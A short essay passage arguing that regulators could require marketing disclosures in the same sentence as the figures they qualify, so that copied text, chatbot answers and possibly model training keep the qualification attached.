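Rules that stop companies from publishing false claims also keep those claims from reaching models, but the rules work slowly and on one company at a time. IntelliVision's claims, for example, were online for more than five years.

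Regulators could help disclosures stay with the figures they qualify by requiring both in the same sentence, for example "blocked 99% of attacks in the company's own test". Text extraction would keep those words, and an article that copied the sentence would copy the disclosure too. A chatbot that retrieved the page could include the disclosure in its answer. The benefit in training is less certain. Slocum and colleagues found that a notice at the top of a document did little to stop a model from learning plausible claims as true, but they did not test a disclosure attached to the claim itself.
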